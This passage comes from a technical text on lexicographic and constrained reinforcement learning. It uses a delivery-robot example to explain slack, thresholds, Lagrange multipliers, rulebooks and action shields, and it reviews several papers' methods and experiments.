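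### What slack permits

Suppose the designer deliberately chooses a larger slack, so that the robot can accept small risks in order to charge. With people's safety first, the delivery robot then behaves as follows:

| Slack on people's safety | Options left for the battery to decide | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stop | Stop |
| 0.2 percentage points | Detour, Stop | Detour |
| 2 percentage points | Corridor, Detour, Stop | Corridor |

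The robot changes its choice at slacks of 0.1 and 2 points. At exactly 2 points, the corridor remains eligible only because the rule allows options that fall short by the full slack. If the risks were estimated, the rule would allow the corridor on some days and rule it out on others.

All three settings pass the scaling check. Multiplying the charging reward by ten, or by ten thousand, leaves the robot's choice unchanged, even at the setting where it takes the corridor with a 2% chance of hitting someone. The check therefore rules out trades in which a larger charging reward leads to more collisions, but it can't measure how much risk the slack already allows. To find that, a tester has to look at the slack or the collision rate.

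Slack limits how much safety the robot can give up, but within that limit the robot will give up safety for even a tiny gain in charging. Suppose the corridor improved the chance of charging only from 80% to 80.1%. With 2 points of slack on safety and none on charging, the robot would still take it and accept an extra 1.9 points of collision risk. A weighted sum with a ratio of 50 would require a gain of 95 points for the same risk. Outside the slack, no amount of charging can get the robot to accept a 3% risk, whereas the weighted sum would allow it for a large enough reward.

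Because the algorithm measures slack from the best available option, the robot's choice can also depend on an option it would never take. Suppose the slack is 1.95 points. If the robot can stop, stopping is the safest option, with zero risk. The corridor is more than 1.95 points riskier, so the robot takes the detour. If stopping becomes impossible, the detour is the safest option, with a risk of 0.1%. The corridor is now only 1.9 points riskier, so the robot takes it. No fixed scoring of the options can produce this behaviour, because removing a losing option never changes which of the others scores highest. A designer should therefore test the robot with different sets of options as well as different rewards.

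The slack is also in the same units as the reward. If the designer multiplies the safety reward by ten and leaves the slack at 0.02, the corridor's shortfall becomes 0.2 and the robot takes the detour again. Skalse and colleagues suggest making the slack a fixed proportion of the best Q-value, between 0 and 1, when the scale of the reward is unknown. This doesn't work for the delivery robot, because the best safety value is Stop's 0 and any proportion of 0 is 0. Even if stopping carried a risk of 0.01%, the proportional rule would exclude every option with a risk of 0.02% or more, including the detour.

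### Ranking needs when actions cannot be listed

An agent that sets motor torques has a continuous range of actions and can't check them one by one. Designers often train such agents with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the parameters $\theta$ of a neural network that chooses the actions. The gradient of the expected return, $\nabla J$, is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises it fastest.

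Skalse and colleagues' version for these agents first raises the return for the top need, $J_1$, until it settles at some level $k_1$. It then raises the second return, $J_2$, on condition that $J_1$ stays above $k_1 - \tau$. A multiplier $\lambda$ enforces the condition:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta_2\left(\nabla J_2 + \lambda \nabla J_1\right)$$

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(k_1 - \tau - J_1)\right)$$

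If the robot is less safe than the condition allows, $\lambda$ grows and later updates push harder towards safety. When the robot is safer than required, $\lambda$ shrinks. The rates $\beta_2$ and $\eta$ control how fast the policy and the multiplier change.

Training for one need at a time would be slow, so the algorithm works on all of them at once at different speeds. The estimates of future reward change fastest, followed by the policy's response to the first need, the multiplier, and the policy's response to the second need. Each rate shrinks to nothing relative to the one before it, so the faster parts of the system can treat the slower ones as nearly fixed. With $\beta_1$ as the learning rate for the first need, the combined update gives that need a weight of $\beta_1 + \lambda\beta_2$ and the second a weight of $\beta_2$. The exchange rate is therefore

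$$\frac{\beta_1}{\beta_2} + \lambda$$

Since $\beta_2$ shrinks faster than $\beta_1$, this ratio grows without limit. At each step the agent follows a weighted sum of two gradients, but the exchange rate changes during training. The method can therefore approach a strict priority even where no finite weight achieves one, as with the robot that chose its own speed. Real training runs, however, end after finitely many steps, so the ratio they reach is finite.

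Skalse and colleagues prove that the method has the same guarantees as the policy-gradient algorithm it is built on. If that algorithm finds only a local optimum for a single reward, the ranked version finds only a local lexicographic optimum. Their two versions, LA2C and LPPO, extend the standard algorithms A2C and PPO.

Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, object that this kind of constrained optimisation still trades progress on a task against respect for the priorities. Their method forbids actions outright. It gives each higher need an indicator $c_i$, which is 1 if an action comes within the slack of the best one in the current state and 0 otherwise. The agent then acts on a single value:

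$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \ln c_i(s,a) + Q_n(s,a)$$

The logarithm of 1 is 0 and the logarithm of 0 counts as minus infinity, so an action that any higher need forbids scores minus infinity. An agent that chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q}$ then has exactly zero chance of choosing a forbidden action, which no finite penalty can achieve. But the designer can't write these scores down in advance, because the indicators depend on the Q-values that the agent learns for the higher needs.

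Rietz and colleagues train the agent on the top need first and then add the others in order. In each later task, the agent can choose only actions that the earlier tasks permit, and it can reuse what it has already learned. The protection depends on the Q-values from the earlier tasks being accurate. If the agent has underestimated the risk of an action, the indicator permits it.

### The 2022 experiments

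Skalse and colleagues compared their algorithms with three methods for learning under constraints (RCPO, AproPO and VaR_AC) on three simulated tasks, running every algorithm ten times on each task. The ranked agents had to minimise a safety cost first and then maximise a reward. The constrained agents had to keep the cost, or the chance of a high cost, under a limit, so the two groups were solving slightly different problems.

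In CartSafe, an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and incurs a cost if the cart leaves a safe region. All the ranked agents learned fairly safe policies, as did RCPO and AproPO. Of these, the value-based ranked agent, LDQN, earned the most reward, about as much as ordinary agents that ignored the cost. LA2C and LPPO reduced the cost more but earned less reward.

GridNav asks the agent to cross a large grid to a goal without entering unsafe squares. On each step, the environment has a 10% chance of moving the agent in a random direction. LDQN was the safest agent but earned no reward. That may be the correct behaviour, because if every route to the goal carries some chance of a push into an unsafe square, an agent that puts safety strictly first should stay away, just as the delivery robot should stop. LA2C and LPPO earned the most reward and were about as safe as RCPO and VaR_AC.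 A designer who prefers the behaviour of LA2C and LPPO to LDQN's doesn't want a strict ranking.

The third task, Intersection, gave a car a reward of 10 for getting through dense traffic to its destination and a penalty of 1 for each collision. Every agent, ranked or constrained, collided about as often as one that drove at random, though the agents still learned to earn more reward. Skalse and colleagues count this in favour of ranking, because a ranked agent falls back on the second objective when the first is too hard.

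For a car, that fallback is dangerous. An agent that hasn't learned which actions cause collisions may give all actions nearly the same safety value. The actions then count as tied, the filter removes none, and the car drives wherever it makes the most progress. The algorithm cannot distinguish a true tie from a failure to learn. A designer could compare the trained agent's collision rate with a random agent's and reject the policy if the rate is no lower.

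Skalse and colleagues also measured how training time changes as the number of needs grows. They generated random environments with 256 or 512 states and four actions, and counted the episodes until each agent's average reward settled. The count grew more slowly than the number of rewards. This result is encouraging for an agent with many needs, but random environments may lack the conflicts that make a real ranking difficult.

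### How slack and thresholds fail

Slack applies to each decision separately, so the losses can add up over a journey. Suppose a robot with 0.2 percentage points of slack passes ten junctions, each with a shortcut that adds 0.1 points of collision risk. Every shortcut is within the slack, so the robot takes all ten. Together they add one percentage point of risk, five times the slack the designer set.

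Skalse and colleagues prove a limit on this effect. Once the agent has finished learning, its return on the top need falls short of the best possible by at most

$$\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a slack of 0.2 percentage points per decision could add up to 100 times as much, or 0.2 expected collisions, discounted over time. To keep the total within 0.2 percentage points, the designer would have to reduce the slack to 0.002 points per decision. Measuring the detour's risk that finely would again take about ten million trials.

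The same limit applies to the second need, but not to the third. Slack on people's safety may allow an option that is much better for the battery but disastrous for the next need, such as delivering on time. The agent then chooses that option because the battery ranks above punctuality. With three or more needs, a small slack on the first can therefore cause a large loss on a lower-ranked one.

Some designs replace slack with a fixed threshold, an absolute level of performance above which the agent treats all options as equally good on that need. Tercan and Prabhu describe the 1998 algorithm as capping each need's value at its threshold before comparing actions. Skalse and colleagues describe it as their own algorithm with zero slack. The two descriptions agree if the threshold is so high that the cap never applies.

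Like other nonlinear rules, a threshold fails if the agent ignores past rewards. If the designer will tolerate two scratches per delivery and the robot has already picked up two, it will accept two more because it compares only future scratches with the threshold. According to Tercan and Prabhu, Vamplew and others had shown that thresholded Q-learning has this weakness.

Random events can make the method too cautious instead. Suppose the designer allows an average collision risk of 1% per trip, and the lobby is crowded on half of all trips. Driving straight through carries a risk of 1.5% when the lobby is crowded and 0.1% when it is empty. Always driving through therefore carries an average risk of 0.8%, which is within the limit. But when the robot reaches a crowded lobby, it compares 1.5% with the 1% limit and turns back. It follows a stricter policy than the designer specified, though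 many people would welcome the caution.

Tercan and Prabhu found another failure in a small maze with no random movement. The agent's first need is to reach a goal, and its second is to avoid bad tiles. Without discounting, walking away from the goal has the same value as walking towards it, as long as the agent can still reach it later. Every action therefore passes the threshold, and the agent may never reach the goal.

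Discounting doesn't solve this. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9, the direct path takes two moves across a bad tile and the clean path takes four. At the start, the direct path is worth 0.9 and the clean path $0.9^3$, or 0.729, so the designer needs a slack of at least 0.171 to let the agent take the clean path. But when the agent stands next to the goal, entering it is worth 1 and bumping into a wall is worth 0.9, because the agent can still enter on the next move. The shortfall is only 0.1, so the slack also allows the agent to bump into the wall forever. A slack small enough to prevent this would force the agent across the bad tile. The designer would need different slacks in different parts of the maze.

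Tercan and Prabhu avoid the problem by training the policy directly. Their agent improves the first need that is still below its threshold and restricts each update so that it doesn't undo progress on higher-ranked needs. The restriction includes a margin that tilts each step slightly towards improving those needs, because a step in a direction that at first leaves a need unchanged can still lower it. Similarly, someone near the top of a dome who steps in a level direction ends up lower because the surface curves down.

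In a maze where the first need was to avoid bad tiles, seven of ten training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time. In a maze where the first need was to reach the goal, four of ten did. This is an improvement on thresholded Q-learning, which fails in these cases, but a method that fails this often in a small maze is not ready to control a robot.

### Projecting the gradients

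A threshold only makes sense if it matches the scale of the reward, and Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, regard the need to tune such thresholds as the main practical weakness of earlier methods for continuous actions. Their algorithm sets them to zero by default. It computes the gradient $g_i$ for each need and looks for the update direction $d$ that comes closest to the gradient of the lowest need, $g_M$, without pointing against any of the gradients:

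$$\min_d \|d - g_M\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i \cdot d \ge 0 \ \text{ for every need } i$$

Suppose a policy has two parameters, and the gradient is $(1, 0)$ for people's safety and $(-1, 1)$ for charging. Following the charging gradient would improve charging but reduce safety. The algorithm projects out the component that reduces safety and moves in the direction $(0, 1)$, which still improves charging and leaves safety unchanged to a first approximation. If the charging gradient were $(-1, 0)$, nothing would remain after the projection and training would stall.

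To avoid stalling, Qiu and colleagues choose a random cut-off in the ranking before each update and ignore the needs below it. If no useful direction exists, they drop the next lowest need and try again. Each need, including those at the top, is therefore sometimes the target for improvement.

They tested the method on a square map where an agent had to stay within the boundary, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, in that order of priority. The table gives the average return on each need after a million steps, over ten training runs. Higher is better, and 0 for the obstacle means the agent avoided it.

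| Method | Staying within the boundary | Avoiding the obstacle | Reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tercan and Prabhu | 100 | −19 | 714 |
| Skalse and colleagues (LPPO) | 100 | −20 | 740 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 98 | 0 | 427 |

The older methods cut through the obstacle to reach the goal, while the new one went round it. But the new method scored 98 on the boundary, the top need, and the older ones scored 100. Under a strict ranking, the older methods would win on that difference alone, whatever the other two columns showed. Qiu and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference to leftover random exploration. Even so, their method is the best only if 98 and 100 count as tied, and the algorithm is supposed to work without that kind of tolerance.

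With two goals, the agent followed the ranking in both orders. It averaged 587 on the first goal and 459 on the second, and when the researchers swapped the ranking, it averaged 591 and 426. Without the random cut-off, the agent scored only 199 on the first goal and 604 on the second, because it spent its early training near the lower-ranked goal and learned too little about the other.

The projection takes little time to compute when there are few needs. With one goal and two safety needs, Qiu and colleagues' routine took 0.93 milliseconds per update, compared with 18.3 for a general-purpose solver. At about 100 goals, both took around three seconds.

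They also trained a simulated humanoid to stay upright, move forward and save energy, in that order, and compared it with a PPO agent that used the benchmark's default weights. Over five runs, the ranked agent scored 108 for moving forward and the weighted agent 62. Its energy penalty was also lower, at 16 against 27. It scored slightly lower on staying upright, the top need, at 543 against 571, though this difference is small compared with the variation between runs. The totals were almost the same, at 624 and 620. Even so, the comparison is better evidence that the default weights undervalue forward movement than that ranking protects the top need.

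### Learning a ranking from recorded data

All the methods so far learn by acting, and so by making mistakes. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent entirely on recorded behaviour, which may include safe and unsafe episodes. In each training step, the agent first adjusts its policy to lower the safety cost and then adjusts it to raise the reward. If the cost exceeds a limit set by the designer, a multiplier increases the penalty for cost in the second adjustment. The agent also has to stay close to the recorded behaviour, because the data can't show what would happen after an action that nobody tried.

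Yang and colleagues tested LexiSafe on 12 simulated control tasks. It kept the average cost under the limit on all of them, as did two other methods, FISOR and LSPC-O. A method that only imitated the safe recordings exceeded the limit on three. On the seven tasks from one of the two benchmark suites, LexiSafe earned an average reward of 0.61, compared with 0.54 for LSPC-O and 0.40 for FISOR. Their average costs, as fractions of the limit, were 0.50, 0.23 and 0.01 respectively.

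If safety strictly came first, FISOR would win this comparison and LexiSafe would come last of the three. Yang and colleagues instead count every cost below the limit as equally safe and then compare rewards. LexiSafe is therefore lexicographic only above the limit, and below it the agent can let cost rise all the way to the limit in return for reward. A designer may want this trade-off, but must then justify the limit.

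Yang and colleagues also compared a version for several ranked costs with a weighted sum, using driving-simulator recordings and costs for crashes and speeding. The ranked agent brought the top cost under its limit first, then the other, and then raised its reward, whichever cost was ranked first. The weighted agent had a fixed weight of 1 on speeding and a weight of 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 on crashes. None of these crash weights gave a satisfactory policy, and raising the weight did not reliably reduce the violations.

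This is evidence against simply raising a weight in offline training, but it doesn't rule out a weighted sum that expresses the right priorities. The training method copies recorded actions in proportion to the exponential of their estimated advantage. At a crash weight of 1,000, a difference of 0.01 in estimated crash cost becomes a difference of 10 in advantage, so one action can count about 22,000 times as much as another. Small errors in the estimates would determine which recordings the agent copies. The ranked agent avoided weights of this size because it had a separate phase for each cost and multipliers that adjusted to the data. Comparing it with a weighted agent that had the same adjustments would show how much of the benefit came from the ranking.

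The amount of data needed is another obstacle. Yang and colleagues' guarantee requires a number of recorded steps that grows with the fourth power of the horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles the horizon and multiplies the requirement by 16.

### Rulebooks

With a complete ranking, the designer must rank every pair of needs, even when there is no good reason to choose. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification Using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) proposed a looser arrangement for self-driving cars. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with a partial ranking. Some rules rank above others, such as avoiding a collision above staying in lane, but the designer may leave other pairs unranked. Each rule gives a trajectory a score for how badly it breaks the rule, with 0 for full compliance.

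One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more severely, there is a higher-ranked rule it breaks less severely. A car can cross a lane marking to avoid a pedestrian, because the collision rule ranks above the lane rule. With a complete ranking, this is the ordinary lexicographic comparison.

Suppose the delivery robot's rulebook ranks people's safety above both charging and keeping doorways clear, but doesn't rank those two against each other. Two routes are equally safe. One has an 80% chance of reaching the charger but blocks a doorway for five seconds, and the other has a 75% chance and blocks nothing. Each route is better on one of the unranked rules and worse on the other, so the rulebook doesn't determine which the robot should take. The robot still has to move, so the designer has to rank one rule above the other or combine the two into a single rule.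 If the combined rule is a weighted sum, the robot can trade charging against keeping doorways clear, but still can't trade either against people's safety.

A need can also be scored by the worst moment in a trajectory, such as the closest the robot came to a person, instead of by the sum of the costs at each step. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs* (Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues, 2025) ranks needs of both kinds. Scoring by the worst moment is another nonlinear rule for which the ordinary Bellman equation fails, so the method adds the worst cost so far to the state.

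This kind of rule can leave a robot circling among people and never reaching its charger. Once it has passed within 20 centimetres of someone, passing other people at 30 centimetres doesn't make its worst moment any worse, so it can keep circling with no further penalty. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by planning over a fixed number of steps and requiring the agent to reach its goal within them.

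## Setting limits and filtering actions

A strict ranking makes the robot as safe as possible before charging counts. If collisions only need to stay rare, a designer can limit them instead and let the robot charge as often as it can within that limit. The limit can apply to an average over many runs, and the robot learns to stay within it during training. It can also apply to single actions, in which case a separate component blocks the forbidden ones.

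### The constrained MDP

A *constrained MDP* keeps one reward for the agent to maximise and gives each of the other needs a cost and a limit. Eitan Altman set out the theory in a 1999 book. In the notation of Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, $J(\pi)$ is the expected discounted reward of a policy, $J_{c_i}(\pi)$ is its expected discounted total of cost $i$, and $d_i$ is the limit on that cost. The agent has to solve

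$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i \ \text{ for every cost } i$$

Suppose the designer limits the delivery robot's average collision risk to 0.5% per low-battery run. The corridor's 2% risk exceeds this limit, so a robot that must always choose the same action takes the detour, which has a 0.1% risk and reaches the charger 80% of the time. This uses only a fifth of the permitted risk. If the robot instead takes the corridor with probability $p$ and the detour otherwise, its average risk is $0.02p + 0.001(1-p)$, which reaches 0.5% when $p$ is 4/19, or about 21%. Its chance of reaching the charger then rises to 84%, the highest possible within the limit. A limit of zero would allow only Stop, as a strict ranking would.

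If the designer knows the transition probabilities, a standard solver can find such a mixture directly. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, describes a policy by the discounted share of time it spends on each action in each state. Every total reward or cost is a weighted sum of these shares, so the search becomes a linear programme. For the robot, with shares $x_C$, $x_D$ and $x_S$ that add up to 1, it is

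$$\max\; 0.99\,x_C + 0.80\,x_D \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0.02\,x_C + 0.001\,x_D \le 0.005$$

With one limit, a corner solution has at most one more non-zero share than there are states, so the agent needs to randomise in at most one state, however large the environment is.

### A weight that adjusts itself

A robot that learns from experience usually handles the limit with a *Lagrange multiplier*, a number $\lambda$ that is never negative:

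$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_c(\pi) - d\right)$$

This works because $\lambda$ can be treated as the choice of an opponent who wants to make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, so the opponent can lower $L$ without bound by raising $\lambda$. If the policy stays within the limit, the opponent's best choice makes the second term zero, which leaves $J(\pi)$. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the best policy within the limit.

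For any fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is a constant, and what remains is a weighted sum with a weight of 1 on the reward and $\lambda$ on the cost. The difference is that the weight changes during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes $\lambda$ as a learned price of violating the constraint. After each batch of runs, the usual rule adjusts this price in the same way as the multiplier in a ranked policy-gradient method:

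$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\right)$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the price rises when the robot breaks the limit and falls when its risk is below it.

The right weight $\lambda$ for the delivery robot is 10, the exchange rate at which Corridor and Detour tie. Corridor scores $0.99 - 0.20 = 0.79$ and Detour scores $0.80 - 0.01 = 0.79$. Adding back $\lambda d$, which is 0.05, gives 0.84, the best chance of charging under the limit. But at this weight every mixture of the two routes has the same score, including always taking the corridor, which carries four times the permitted risk. The learned weight alone therefore doesn't determine the correct mixture, in which the robot takes the corridor 21% of the time.

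Szepesvári shows that this problem is general. When $\lambda$ is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary MDP, which always has an optimal deterministic policy, but every deterministic policy may be suboptimal in the constrained problem. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a reward fixed in advance for each state and action cannot express all the goals in a wider class that includes constrained MDPs.

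### Why training oscillates

Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0, $\eta$ is 100, and after each batch the robot takes whichever route scores best at the current weight. A batch in the corridor raises $\lambda$ by 1.5, and a batch on the detour lowers it by 0.4. The robot takes the corridor for the first seven batches, until $\lambda$ reaches 10.5, and then keeps switching between the routes.

In the long run, the robot takes the corridor in 4 of every 19 batches, which is the correct 21%. The average over training therefore meets the limit, even though the robot never learns the mixture. A designer who stops training at an arbitrary batch has roughly a one-in-five chance of delivering a robot that always takes the corridor. One remedy is to save the policies from many batches and have the finished robot pick one at random for each run.

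Multiplying the charging reward by ten leaves the best mixture unchanged and raises the correct multiplier $\lambda$ to 100, so in theory a constrained agent passes the scaling check. But during training, $\lambda$ takes 67 batches to reach its correct value instead of seven, and the robot spends all of them in the corridor. Many programs cap $\lambda$, and if the cap is 50, the robot never leaves. A tester should run the check on the trained agent and also count collisions during training.

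Szepesvári simulated a similar problem with one state and two actions and found that only the variable with the slower schedule converged. He concluded that the policy should change more slowly than the multiplier, and was surprised that nearly all the papers he knew did the reverse. Even with his schedule, the policy oscillated and converged slowly.

A very fast multiplier also causes trouble, because the weight can jump from one extreme to the other even if the agent estimates its costs perfectly. For a fixed policy with average cost $c$, the multiplier's objective is $\lambda(d-c)$, where $d$ is the limit. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the exact solution is zero when $c$ is below $d$ and the largest permitted value when $c$ is above it.

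Their method makes the response gradual by adding a quadratic term, $\lambda^2/(2\beta)$, to the objective. It also uses a second average, $m$, which gives more weight to runs with a high penalised return. The penalty begins when $c + m$ exceeds $d$, with $m$ measured at $\lambda = 0$. If every run has about the same cost, $m$ is close to $c$ and the penalty begins at about half the limit, which gives the agent some warning. Because the response is gradual, the policy may settle slightly above the limit. For small environments, Yu and colleagues prove a bound on this excess that shrinks as $\beta$ grows, but their bound on the lost reward grows with $\beta$.

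Belouadah and colleagues attack the delay from the policy's side. When a policy breaks the limit, their method adds an immediate correction to $\lambda$, so the effective multiplier is

$$\lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\, g)}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert^2}$$

where $g$ is the predicted excess cost, $\nabla g$ its gradient and $\alpha$ a setting between 0 and 1. A steep gradient means that a small change to the policy removes a lot of cost, so the correction is gentle. On a flat slope it is stronger. It vanishes once the policy is back within the limit, and so leaves the solutions of the original problem unchanged.

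Other designs borrow from control engineering. In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel set the multiplier from the current excess cost, the accumulated excess and the rate of change. *LOCU* (2026) tried this with several limits at once and got fairly stable results only within a narrow range of settings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of outside disturbances and treats the 2020 design as a special case. The paper's evidence comes only from simulation. A separate multiplier for every state would let the designer limit risk locally. However, *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that using a neural network to supply these multipliers makes the swings worse and can penalise safe places merely because they are near a hazard.

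### What the benchmarks measure

Early work tried to keep each update within the limit. Constrained Policy Optimization, published in 2017, predicts how a small change to the policy will affect its cost and chooses the most rewarding change that keeps the predicted cost under the limit. According to Belouadah and colleagues, methods of this family have strong guarantees but require heavy matrix calculations, and simpler methods did as well or better in tests from 2019. Those tests came with Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* credits Safety Gym and its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, with making multiplier methods a common baseline.

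Yu and colleagues tested their method on a newer benchmark, HASARD, where the agent sees only first-person camera images. The method earned a higher average reward than the human baseline in six of 18 settings, and in all six it kept its average cost within the limit. In four of those six, its average cost was also lower than the human baseline's. Yu and colleagues believe that no earlier method beat the human baseline on both reward and cost in several settings.

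The method controlled the average cost well, but the limits were 5 units in three of the tasks and 50 in the others. An agent can meet a limit of 50 and still do harm in every episode. The result is also no evidence that the same method could keep a collision risk at 0.5%, because rare events provide little data for adjusting the multiplier. At that risk, a batch of 200 runs contains one collision on average and none about 37% of the time. The multiplier falls after a batch with no collisions, even though the policy may be as dangerous as before.

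### Random policies and where the robot starts

The best constrained policy can also depend on where runs begin. Suppose half of the robot's low-battery runs start in the lobby and half start in a basement beside the charger, where charging carries no risk. Because the basement runs are harmless, a 0.5% limit on average risk allows a 1% risk on each lobby run, and the robot takes the corridor on 47% of lobby runs. If every run starts in the lobby, it takes the corridor on only 21%. People in the lobby face twice the average limit in the first case, although the lobby is the same in both.

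Szepesvári uses a two-state example to prove that the best policy under a limit can depend on where runs begin. Moving from left to right earns 1 on the main reward and −1 on a second reward, whose average must not fall below zero. An agent already on the right earns 1 on both, and only immediate rewards count. If 60% of runs begin on the left, an agent that starts there should stay a third of the time. If all runs begin there, it should always stay.

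Unlike ordinary and ranked MDPs, constrained MDPs violate the Independence axiom, as Shakerinava and colleagues point out. Mixing two options with the same third one can change their order. Under a 0.5% risk limit, Detour ranks above Corridor because only Detour is acceptable. If the robot instead stops on 80% of runs and takes one of the two routes on the rest, the Corridor mixture has a 19.8% chance of charging and a 0.4% risk, while the Detour mixture has a 16% chance and a 0.02% risk. Both mixtures are within the limit, and the Corridor mixture ranks higher because the robot is more likely to charge.

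A designer may reasonably refuse to choose at random who faces a 2% risk. Szepesvári mentions accountability and explainability as objections to random policies. He also proves that it is NP-hard to check whether any policy without randomness meets the limits, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. The answer is easy for the delivery robot, which can always take the detour and give up four percentage points of charging.

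### What a limit still permits

A limit does not penalize risk below it, just as a ranking does not penalize risk within its slack. If the corridor raised the chance of charging only from 80% to 80.1%, the robot would still take it 21% of the time, which would add 0.4 percentage points of risk and only about 0.02 points to its chance of charging.

A limit on average risk also lets an agent offset a safety improvement in one place by taking more risk in another. If the building's owner makes the detour safer, so that its risk falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, the robot can take the corridor on 25% of its trips instead of 21% and keep the average risk at 0.5%. The robot then recharges slightly more often, but pedestrians as a group are no safer.

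A limit per run says little about a year of runs. A robot that takes the detour once a day has a chance of at least one collision within the year of

$$1 - 0.999^{365} \approx 0.31$$

If the robot uses its full allowance of 0.5% a day, its chance of a collision within a year is 84%. To keep that yearly chance at 1%, the designer would have to lower the daily limit to about 0.00275%. The robot could then take the detour on roughly one day in 36 and would have to stop on the others. With 100 robots taking the detour daily, the company should expect 36 or 37 collisions a year. The designer should therefore decide how many collisions are acceptable over the life of the fleet and calculate the limit per run from that number.

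Discounting weakens limits on costs far in the future. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision 1,000 steps away adds only 0.00004 to the discounted cost. Agnihotri's (2025) dissertation, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, develops a method for limiting the long-run average cost per step, where late collisions count as much as early ones. It also develops a method for episodes of fixed length, and later applies limits to the training of language models.

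### Averages, probabilities and single runs

Write $C$ for the total cost of one run. A designer can limit its average, the probability that it exceeds some level, or its value in every run:

$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le d \qquad\quad \Pr(C > c) \le \varepsilon \qquad\quad C \le c \ \text{ in every run}$$

Suppose robot A picks up one scratch on every run, while robot B picks up none on 99% of runs and 100 on the rest. Both average one scratch, so a limit on the average accepts both or rejects both. A limit of two scratches on at least 95% of runs accepts both. It would still accept B if its bad runs caused 10,000 scratches, because it counts only whether a run exceeds two scratches, not by how much. Of these three limits, only a limit of two scratches on every run rejects B and accepts A.

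A limit on the average also limits how often extreme runs can occur. If a cost is never negative and its average is at most $d$, the chance that it reaches $c$ is at most $d/c$. With an average limit of one scratch, at most 1% of runs can have 100 or more scratches, and B reaches that maximum.

For an event that happens at most once per run, such as the robot's collision, the average number per run equals the probability that it happens. If the designer wants no collision in any run, the limit is zero and the robot must stop. For damage that builds up, such as scratches, the designer has to add the remaining allowance to the state, just as nonlinear rewards require adding running totals.

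### Penalties, limits and rankings side by side

In an appendix, Shakerinava and colleagues compare three ways to handle a risk $R$ and a cost $C$ over the available policies $x$. Here $C$ is the negative of the expected reward, so that lower is better for both:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Limit:} \quad & \min_x C(x) \ \text{ subject to } \ R(x) \le \delta \\
\text{Penalty:} \quad & \min_x\; C(x) + \lambda R(x) \\
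\text{Ranking:} \quad & \operatorname{lex\,min}_x\; \left(R(x),\, C(x)\right)
\end{aligned}$$

In their example, an agent must reach a target on the far side of an unsafe region. The cost is the length of the path, and the risk is the portion of it inside the region. The penalty method produces a shorter path that cuts through the region, while the ranking produces one that goes around it. The limit can produce either path, depending on $\delta$, and produces the same path as the ranking when $\delta = 0$.

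The delivery robot brings out further differences when its options change:

| Situation | Penalty, ratio 50 | Limit of 0.5% | Strict ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three options available | Detour | Corridor 21%, Detour 79% | Stop |
| Charging reward multiplied by ten | Corridor | Corridor 21%, Detour 79% | Stop |
| Detour closed | Stop | Corridor 25%, Stop 75% | Stop |
| Stopping impossible, detour risk 1% | Detour | No policy keeps the limit | Detour |

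The penalty fails the scaling check in the second row, but it is the only one of the three methods that weighs the extra charging against the extra risk. When the detour is closed, the penalty stops the robot, while the limit sends it into the corridor in a quarter of the runs because the allowance permits that much risk.

In the last row, no option meets the limit, so the limit can't determine the robot's choice. Under a multiplier method, $\lambda$ rises with every batch because the robot always exceeds the limit, and eventually the robot chooses the least dangerous option, as it does under the ranking. A cap on $\lambda$ can stop it from rising that far, so the designer should decide what the robot does when it can't meet the limit instead of leaving that to the training program.

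### Filtering actions with a shield

A limit on an average allows individual runs to exceed it, and an agent that learns the limit by trial and error has to break it first. An *action filter*, or *shield*, avoids both problems by checking each action before the agent carries it out. The agent can choose freely among the permitted actions, but the filter blocks forbidden ones regardless of their reward.

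A strict shield needs a model of the environment and a list of forbidden states. It starts with the set $W_0$ of all states that are not forbidden and repeatedly removes those from which the agent can no longer be sure of staying in the set:

$$W_{k+1} = \left\{\, s \in W_k : \text{some action in } s \text{ leads only to states in } W_k \,\right\}$$

The calculation ends when a round removes no states. In each remaining state, the shield permits the actions that are certain to keep the agent inside the set.

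Suppose a robot heads for a wall at up to three cells per step and can change its speed by one cell per step. The first round removes the state with speed 3 and one free cell ahead, because braking to speed 2 still takes the robot into the wall. It also removes speed 2 with no free cells. The second round removes speed 3 with two free cells, because braking leads to speed 2 with none, which the first round removed. With three free cells, the robot can stop in time. The shield therefore makes the robot brake while it still has room to stop, whereas a rule that only forbade hitting the wall would act too late.

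If the model includes everything that can happen and the robot starts inside the set, the robot never enters a forbidden state. This holds both during and after training, however badly the agent has learned. The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. A shield that assumes people walk at no more than two metres per second does not protect someone who runs, and a faulty sensor can report the wrong state for the robot.

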